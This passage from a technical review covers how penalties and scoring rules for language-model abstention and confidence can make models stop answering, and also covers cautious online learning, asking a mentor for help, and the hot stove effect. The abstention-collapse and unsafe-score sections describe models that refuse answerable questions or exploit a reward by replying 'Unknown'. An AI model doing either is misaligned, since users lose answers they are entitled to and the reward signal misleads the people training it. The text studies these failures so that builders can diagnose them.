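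With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust its behavior to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. When the division was restored, its behavior no longer varied with the target, which is good evidence for the paper's explanation.

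However, 81% is still short of the highest target, 90%. Results were weakest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as for a model trained only to be right. It lost fewer points than that model, so it must have abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate. It had not learned to tell which of its answers were likely to be right.

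### Explaining the reported successes

Some developers have trained models with a penalty for wrong answers and an option to abstain, and the models still answer questions. For example, TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) uses GRPO with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues report that it reduces hallucinations without runaway refusal.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction. Setting the penalty to 1 has no effect when it is already 1. A model also needs to be right only half the time for answering to be worthwhile on average, and they think TruthRL's training data probably met this condition. They add that a rising average reward isn't evidence against their theory, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

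The first two points are convincing, although Che and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of TruthRL's starting model on its training questions. The last point shows only that reward curves can't establish whether the model has collapsed. A high answer rate on questions the model knows would be evidence that it hasn't. Builders can apply the average-score condition before training starts. A model that gets 60% of the training questions right would average 0.2 points per answer with a penalty of 1 but −1 with a penalty of 4, so the higher penalty puts it at risk of collapse. Removing some of the questions that the model almost never gets right would reduce that risk, but it would also remove examples that could teach the model to abstain.

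A smaller study found no clear benefit from this kind of training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each. They varied the number of responses compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. The differences between the methods changed direction from run to run. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 percentage points.

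The rewards Terven and colleagues chose may be part of the reason. A right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one scored −t. If every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. He and colleagues get the same rewards when they keep b at 1 throughout training, and their model couldn't distinguish between targets in that case. With b at 0, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 1/(1 − t), so the target still affects the signal when every response is an answer. The amount of training may matter too, since Terven and colleagues used 504 questions for each run and He and colleagues used 30,000.

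### Scoring a reported confidence

The alternative is to make the model answer every training question and state how confident it is. The builder applies the answer threshold later, when the system is in use. Damani and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Its reward is the Brier score variant described earlier, which adds 1 point for a right answer.

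This avoids the collapse because the model can't avoid being scored by staying silent. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence c is 2(p − c). If a model has a 0.9 chance of being right but reports a confidence of 0, the slope is 1.8, which strongly pushes its confidence up. Under the abstention method, a model that has stopped answering the same question gets almost no push to start again.

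Che and colleagues trained a report of this kind on the same mixture of questions that had made their small model stop answering. Coverage rose from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the larger model, both figures ended above 90%. The researchers computed the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple formula, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words equally well.

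They also recommend giving more than 1 point for a right answer. In RLCR, a model that reports a confidence of 0 earns nothing whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to find a better answer. They used 2 points for a right answer, so the model always has that incentive.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A badly weighted score can even reward a model for answering wrongly. One example is the Brier score variant described earlier, which doubles the squared terms but keeps the extra point at 1.

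Tan and colleagues worked out a general test for scores that reward honest confidence. For an honest model, the slope of the expected score with respect to the probability of being right is

f(c) − g(c),

where f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If this difference is negative at some confidence, a model at that level would gain by becoming slightly worse. The reward for right answers rises with confidence and the reward for wrong ones falls, so the builder only needs to check the lowest confidence the model can state. The score is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. With the doubled Brier score, a right answer earns −1 at a confidence of 0 and a wrong one earns 0, so the score fails.

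The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with safe and unsafe scores, on questions that come with source documents. Each question had two of its documents removed at random, so the model sometimes had to answer without the text it needed.

| Reward | Passes the test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, no confidence score | Yes | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
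| Brier plus 1 point (RLCR) | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | Yes | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| Doubled Brier plus 1 point | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic plus 1 point | No | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier without the extra point | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because giving up scores better than answering when the chance of being right is below 0.5, which is more common among hard questions. The logarithmic score has a higher threshold, about 0.65, and reduced accuracy more. By the end of training, a model trained with an unsafe score might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

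The doubled Brier score barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so testing a score on one dataset can't show that it is safe. Average accuracy can also rise during training while the model stops attempting the hardest questions, so builders should split results by difficulty.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. On the mathematics problems where the doubled Brier score failed completely, the hybrid passed the test but reduced accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy questions and from 39% to 23% on medium ones. With RLCR's score, accuracy on the same questions fell by 2 points or less. Builders who choose the hybrid for its heavy penalty on confident errors should check accuracy as well as calibration.

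Scaling down a logarithmic score and limiting the range of confidence can make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithm by about 0.19 and saw no sign of deliberate failure. The scaled score passes the test for confidences above about 0.005.

### Leaning towards caution or confidence

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of safe score affects the trained model's confidence. They ordered eight scores from those that penalize underconfidence more to those that penalize overconfidence more. At one end, the model gets a point for a right answer and no score for its confidence. RLCR's score is in the middle, and the hybrid is at the other end.

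The trained models mostly followed this order. On one set of mathematics problems, the small Qwen model was most overconfident when trained with no score for confidence, and well calibrated when trained with either RLCR's score or the hybrid. The trend also appeared with other datasets and two other models, except in one case where many responses had an invalid format. Developers can therefore use the score to make a model more cautious, as the earlier theory suggested. The models had about 2 to 4 billion parameters, so these experiments don't establish how large the effect would be in bigger ones.

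He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, which puts the target accuracy, t, in the prompt. They scored both methods at ten targets from 0 to 0.9, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The shortfall in the table is how many percentage points accuracy fell below the target, on average, with no credit for exceeding it.

| Model size | Method | Average score | Average shortfall |
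|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Target in the prompt | 0.214 | 1.3 |
| 4 billion | RLCR | 0.235 | 9.0 |
| 30 billion | Target in the prompt | 0.261 | 0.1 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 0.236 | 2.5 |

These figures pool all the questions, so the larger and easier tests count most. With the eight tests weighted equally, the larger model's shortfalls were 8.3 and 9.2 points. When the larger model answered the same share of questions under each method, the error rates were similar, so neither method was clearly better at picking which questions to answer.

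In practice, the two methods differ in how finely a user can adjust them. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 had the same effect. The other model responded to changes of 0.01 in the target, even at targets up to 0.95 that it had never seen in training. For most builders, the confidence report is still the better starting point, because it can't lead the model to stop answering and they can change the threshold without involving the model. A target in the prompt is worth the extra trouble when users need fine control or very high reliability.

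### What a stated confidence measures

All of this assumes that a model's stated confidence can be made to reflect how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it usually reflects whether the model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. He had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then showed them their answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this second question when they rated their confidence.

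He measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers that the models later gave from ones they withheld. A value of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means that confidence was always higher in one group than in the other. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, numerical confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers with values between 0.51 and 0.68. Their values for separating given from withheld answers were typically 0.20 higher. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options were better at separating right from wrong answers, with values between 0.62 and 0.80, and were typically about equally good at both tasks.

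If a model decides whether to answer by checking its confidence, that confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. To test whether this explained the gap, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but its relation to correctness fell almost to chance. In one model, he also shifted the internal activity associated with stated confidence, which changed how often the model later abstained. Stated confidence also predicted the decision to answer better than it predicted correctness in four models that reason step by step.

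This is a strong argument against asking an ordinary model how sure it is and treating the reply as a probability. It is weaker against RLCR and similar methods, because they train the model's stated confidence on whether its answers are right, and Tan and colleagues got well-calibrated reports that way. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Repeating Kumaran's test on models trained with such scores would show whether training changes what stated confidence measures. Builders with access to a model's option probabilities should compare them with its stated confidence before relying on either.

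### Checking answers with a separate model

Another solution is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second one to judge its answers. Terven and colleagues did this alongside their reinforcement learning experiments. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, labelled them right or wrong, and trained an adapted copy of the same model to predict the label from the question and answer. They calibrated its predictions on 500 other questions. The system shows an answer only if its estimated probability of being right is above the threshold.

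They compared this selector with a simpler filter, which prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and calibrates the probability it gives to "True". They applied both methods to the same answers. The table gives averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using the reinforcement learning method that did best on the trivia questions. The scores use the same points as the training rewards. The second test, NQ-Open, also contains factual questions, from a different source.

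| Method | Trivia: coverage | Trivia: error rate | Trivia: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: error rate | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
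| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On the trivia questions, the selector gave more answers than the filter and made fewer mistakes. Giving the filter the same 8,000 labels didn't help, so the selector must have learned something that the original "True" probability didn't contain. Training the three selectors took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs, but the selector needs an extra step after every answer.

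Automatic grading is a weakness of the study and of training with penalties in general. Terven and colleagues marked an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor tidying. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong by the program were right. The sample wasn't random, so this doesn't give the overall error rate, and the selector kept its advantage on the trivia questions after the corrections. But grading mistakes can make a model too cautious. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten, an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an 85.5% chance of being marked right, so a model with a threshold of 0.9 should abstain.

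On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector could still rank the answers fairly well, but its probabilities were too high because Terven and colleagues had calibrated them only on trivia questions. Before using a selector on a new kind of question, a builder should recalibrate it on some labelled answers to questions of that kind.

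## Measuring what caution costs in learning speed

Abstaining, revising slowly and avoiding risky actions all delay learning. For a simple learner, a builder can calculate the delay before training starts.

Suppose a learner has a constant learning rate α, and the observations have independent noise with variance σ². While the true value stays the same, each update multiplies the estimate's variance by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ² from the new observation. The two effects balance when the variance is

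ασ²/(2 − α).

If the true value then jumps, each observation leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap between the estimate and the new value, so closing 90% of the gap takes ln 0.1/ln(1 − α) observations. The table's third column gives the number of observations whose ordinary average would have the same variance as the estimate.

| Learning rate | Long-run variance | Equivalent average | Observations to close 90% of a jump |
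|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010σ² | 99 | 114 |
| 0.05 | 0.026σ² | 39 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.053σ² | 19 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.11σ² | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 3 | 4 |

For small learning rates, the variance multiplied by the delay is always about 1.15σ². Halving the variance therefore doubles the delay, and no constant learning rate improves both.

The best compromise depends on how often the value jumps. If it jumps by J once every N observations, and the learner has time to catch up in between, the average squared error of its estimate is

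(ασ² + J²/(Nα))/(2 − α).

The term ασ² comes from noise, and J²/(Nα) comes from the estimate lagging after jumps. With jumps of 5σ every 100 observations, the average squared error is 1.37σ² for a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.67σ² for a rate of 0.5. With jumps every 10,000 observations, it is 0.066σ² for a rate of 0.1 and 0.34σ² for a rate of 0.5, so the lower rate now has about one-fifth the error.

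### The delay from capped errors

Capping large errors makes the delay much longer. Huber's usual cap of 1.345σ reduces precision by only about 5% when the noise is normal, but it limits a learner with a rate of 0.1 to steps of 0.1345σ. If the true value jumps by 20σ, this learner needs about 139 observations, ignoring noise, to come within 1.345σ of the new value, compared with about 26 without the cap.

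The gap widens for larger jumps. A jump of 40σ takes 288 observations with the cap and 33 without it, because the capped learner moves at a constant speed while the uncapped one takes larger steps when it is further from the target.

One remedy is to lift the cap after several large errors with the same sign. When the estimate is right and the noise is normal, an error exceeds the cap in a given direction about 9% of the time. The probability of three in a row on the same side is about 0.0014, so false alarms are rare. If the learner lifts the cap after three such errors, it recovers from the 20σ jump in 29 observations instead of 139.

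The learner can recover even faster if it also raises its learning rate, as in the earlier check for repeated signs. With a Kalman gain, this means raising P. If R = σ², a P of 0.11σ² gives a gain of 0.1. If the learner lifts the cap after three large errors and resets P to 100σ², the gain becomes 0.99 and the fourth observation closes nearly the whole gap. The next gains are about 1/2 and 1/3, so the learner soon returns to averaging. However, its estimate is briefly almost as noisy as a single observation.

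Resetting P without lifting the cap would let the next ten observations move the estimate by only about 3.9σ, because the gain shrinks again and each error still counts as 1.345σ.

Both remedies rely on faulty readings being independent. A stuck sensor repeats the same wrong value, and after three readings the learner would follow it. The learner needs a second source of information to protect against this.

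### Saying "I don't know" instead of guessing

A learner that must never be wrong can take far longer to learn than one that can learn from its mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that may say "I don't know" but may not give a wrong answer. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and an adversary chooses the questions. Every answer must be within a set tolerance of the truth. A single answer outside that tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The learner observes the outcome after each "I don't know", and its performance depends on how many times it has to say this.

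When the outcomes have no noise, the learner can answer when all the remaining rules agree and admit ignorance when they don't. Each admission eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules admits ignorance at most 1,023 times.

Some problems require that many. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 codes opens a lock, and the learner must say whether each code it sees will work. Until it has seen the right code or ruled out all 1,023 wrong ones, it can't be sure about a new one. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can say "no" to every new code and be wrong only once.

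For any set of 1,024 rules, a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied learners that are allowed some mistakes but can also say "I don't know". If there are H rules and the learner is allowed k mistakes, their method says "I don't know" at most (k + 1)H^(1/(k + 1)) times.

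| Mistakes allowed | Maximum admissions for 1,024 rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

The zeros in the table come from the simpler methods already described. To see why allowing one mistake helps so much, suppose the learner follows the majority when fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and otherwise admits ignorance. Each admission eliminates at least 32 rules, so there can be no more than 32 admissions before the mistake. After the mistake, fewer than 32 rules remain, and the learner can tell them apart with fewer than 32 further admissions. Sayedi and colleagues lower the total from 64 to about 45 by adjusting the cut-off during learning.

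A builder who can tolerate a few mistakes can therefore avoid most of the "I don't know" answers by allowing those mistakes early. But this calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, so it doesn't apply when one could be fatal.

Noise also raises the number of admissions. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ of succeeding, Li and colleagues give a bound of

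ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

tosses. With ε and δ both equal to 0.05, this is 738. If the learner could observe the probability directly, it would need only one admission.

These guarantees apply only when the correct rule is among the candidates. An ensemble that answers only when all its members agree works similarly, but it has no such guarantee because every member may be wrong.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

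When a mistake could do permanent harm, a learner can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analysed an agent that can ask a mentor to show it the right action. They defined a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash. They scored the agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step.

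The agent never observes these chances. It assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. In any new situation, it predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor.

This isn't enough in general. The situations may fall into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps has to guess in most of these regions. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long enough run the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

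If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a world where mistakes were harmless, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and how often it asks the mentor for help both approach zero as the run gets longer. The agent's safety still depends on the mentor, since matching a careless mentor provides little protection.

In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards. An agent that avoids disaster by doing nothing wouldn't succeed here. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as

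T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Dividing by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks. For a million steps, leaving out constant factors, the shares are:

| Features | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten features, reducing the share to a tenth of its value would take 10²² times as many steps. The number grows so quickly because the agent needs familiar examples throughout the space of possible situations, and with ten features, halving the distance between examples takes about a thousand times as many of them.

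These are worst-case guarantees, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They expect that starting with recorded examples could substantially reduce the number of questions. It would also be sensible for a builder to start this way and save the mentor's time for situations the records don't cover.

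### How avoidance preserves mistakes

A cautious learner that can't ask for help may avoid whatever looks bad. This also prevents it from collecting the evidence that would correct a mistaken estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

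The effect can also occur in a learner that isn't pessimistic. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner corrects its overestimates but keeps its underestimates if it pursues options with good estimates and avoids those with bad ones. He extends the argument to learners that choose an apparently worse option less often instead of abandoning it.

Suppose a familiar option always pays 0, and a new one pays 0.5 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A learner tries the new option and continues as long as its average payoff stays above 0. The first payoff is negative 31% of the time, and the learner gives up immediately. Eventually, 47% of such learners abandon the better option. If the standard deviation is 2, this rises to 69%, although the average payoff is the same. The noise makes the learner look averse to risk even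 though it compares only averages.

Revising estimates less after each payoff can weaken this effect. If a learner starts with an estimate of 1 for the new option and the first payoff is −1, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.8 and the learner tries again, while a rate of 0.9 lowers it to −0.8 and the learner gives up. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise adaptation leads to more risky and novel choices, but also makes a learner persist longer with options that really are poor. If the new option always paid −1, the learner with a rate of 0.1 would abandon it after seven tries, and the learner with a rate of 0.9 after the first.

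The two kinds of caution can have opposite effects on exploration. Revising estimates slowly keeps a learner with high initial estimates exploring, while lowering the estimates of unfamiliar options makes it stop sooner. Slow revision doesn't help if the initial estimate is too low to justify a first try. In reinforcement learning, *Cal-QL* addresses this problem by putting a floor under value estimates.

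Li and colleagues give an example in which a learner gets stuck even though the data contain no noise. An agent repeatedly crosses a network with three routes and must learn what each type of road costs. The best route costs 12, but the agent starts with one that costs 13. If it relies on a formula that fits the costs it has seen, and the formula predicts 14 for both other routes, it never tries them. An agent that tracks what it knows would notice that the best route includes a road whose cost it can't work out from the other roads' costs. It could assume for now that the road costs nothing, try the route on the next trip and find that it costs only 12.

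Optimism about the unknown is reasonable here because a bad route wastes only one trip, but it could be fatal in Plaut and colleagues' setting. The builder therefore has to decide whether a learner that recognizes its ignorance should explore, ask or stay away, based on the harm a trial could do.

In research on organizations, *Cautious Exploitation* similarly treats updating beliefs and choosing how much to explore as separate mechanisms. Because they are separate, a builder can reduce the hot stove effect without making the estimates less accurate by reserving a small share of choices for options that currently look worse.

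### Reducing avoidance as uncertainty falls

Caution would slow learning less if it faded as the learner gained experience. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) tested this idea on simulated agents and on people.

The simulated agent combines two systems. One estimates each action's value from both rewards and punishments. The other predicts only punishments and biases the agent toward withdrawing from places where it predicts them, much as fear does in animals. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the fear system's influence.

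The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point, and some squares on the way deducted 0.1 points each. With a fixed ω of up to 0.5, a more fearful agent accumulated less pain but took more steps to learn the task. With ω at 0.9, the agent did poorly on both measures because it kept wandering instead of heading for the goal.

A second maze showed the hot stove effect more directly. The left branch led to a reward of 0.1. The right branch was slightly better overall because it led to a reward of 1, behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. The higher the fixed fear weight, the less the agent learned about the value of the squares leading to the larger reward.

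Mahajan then made ω depend on uncertainty. The agent kept a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and ω was proportional to that average, up to a maximum of 1. Fear therefore influenced the agent strongly at first and less as its predictions improved. In the first grid, this agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed ω of 0.5 and learned much more efficiently.

The size of past errors is an imperfect measure of model uncertainty because it also includes noise. One move in ten went wrong at random, so the errors never disappeared and ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling close to 0, even though the agent's ordinary value estimates already include the average harm from these random slips. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble would be a better guide to model uncertainty.

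The human evidence is weaker. Twenty-eight people in virtual reality saw four kinds of jellyfish and tried to avoid a painful electric shock by either reaching towards each one or withdrawing. For two kinds, a shock followed half the time in the first half of the 240 trials, whichever response people chose. In the second half, the correct response prevented the shock 80% of the time for every kind. If people adjust their fear to uncertainty, their bias towards withdrawing should have weakened.

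Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. Mahajan attributes this to noisy measures that couldn't separate fear from random exploration. A model with a changing fear weight fit the data better than one with a fixed weight. But uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear response that faded with time might fit just as well. Mahajan suggests a balanced version of the experiment in which outcomes also become less certain for some cues.

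The simulations are the more useful evidence for builders. They support starting with strong avoidance and relaxing it as model uncertainty falls, as long as the agent still gathers enough experience to reduce that uncertainty.

### Checking whether a cautious learner is still learning

When the error curve is flat, the learner may have reached the limit set by noise or may have stopped improving before it. The builder can start by training two copies of the learner on recorded or simulated data, one with the cautious settings and one without. For each copy, the builder should plot error on held-back data against the number of outcomes seen, with separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

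If the plain copy reaches the required accuracy after 2,000 outcomes and the cautious copy after 5,000, caution requires 3,000 more outcomes. The builder can weigh that delay against the harm avoided during learning. If the cautious copy's error levels off well above the plain copy's, more data probably won't close the gap.

The next test is to add a known jump to the recorded data and count the observations until the learner recovers. For a learning rate of 0.1 and a jump of 20σ, the calculations above predict about 26 observations without a cap and 139 with one. A much longer delay means something else is blocking the updates, such as a noise estimate that has grown along with the errors.

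Four other curves help to locate the problem:

| Curve | Useful caution | Stalled learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors with their signs | Positive and negative errors balance | Most errors stay on one side |
| Share of errors above a 1.345σ cap | Near 18% if the noise is normal | Stays far above the expected share |
| Rate of abstaining or asking for help | Falls for inputs that become familiar | Stays high even for familiar inputs |
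| Number of times the learner has tried each option | Rejected options have enough trials to justify rejecting them | Some options have few trials and get no new ones |

A simple test of the signs is to raise an alarm when 15 or more of the last 20 errors fall on the same side. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens about 4% of the time. As with calibration, the builder should run the test separately for each type of input. The builder should also put the learning rate on the same plot. The rate should fall as an estimate becomes more certain, but if it falls while the errors stay mostly on one side, the learner is becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

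A high rate of abstention needs a different test, since the questions may be hard. The builder can require the learner to answer a sample of the questions it abstained on, in a setting where mistakes do no harm. The abstentions are justified if most of the answers are wrong, but if most are right, the learner is abstaining on questions it can already answer, as in the collapse described in the previous section.

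Rejected options also need occasional trials, because the learner no longer chooses them and so gets no evidence about them. Reserving 1% of 10,000 decisions for one such option gives 100 trials. If its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to detect an underestimate of 0.5. Where a trial could cause lasting harm, the builder should get this evidence from a simulation or a mentor, and have the learner keep avoiding the option until then.
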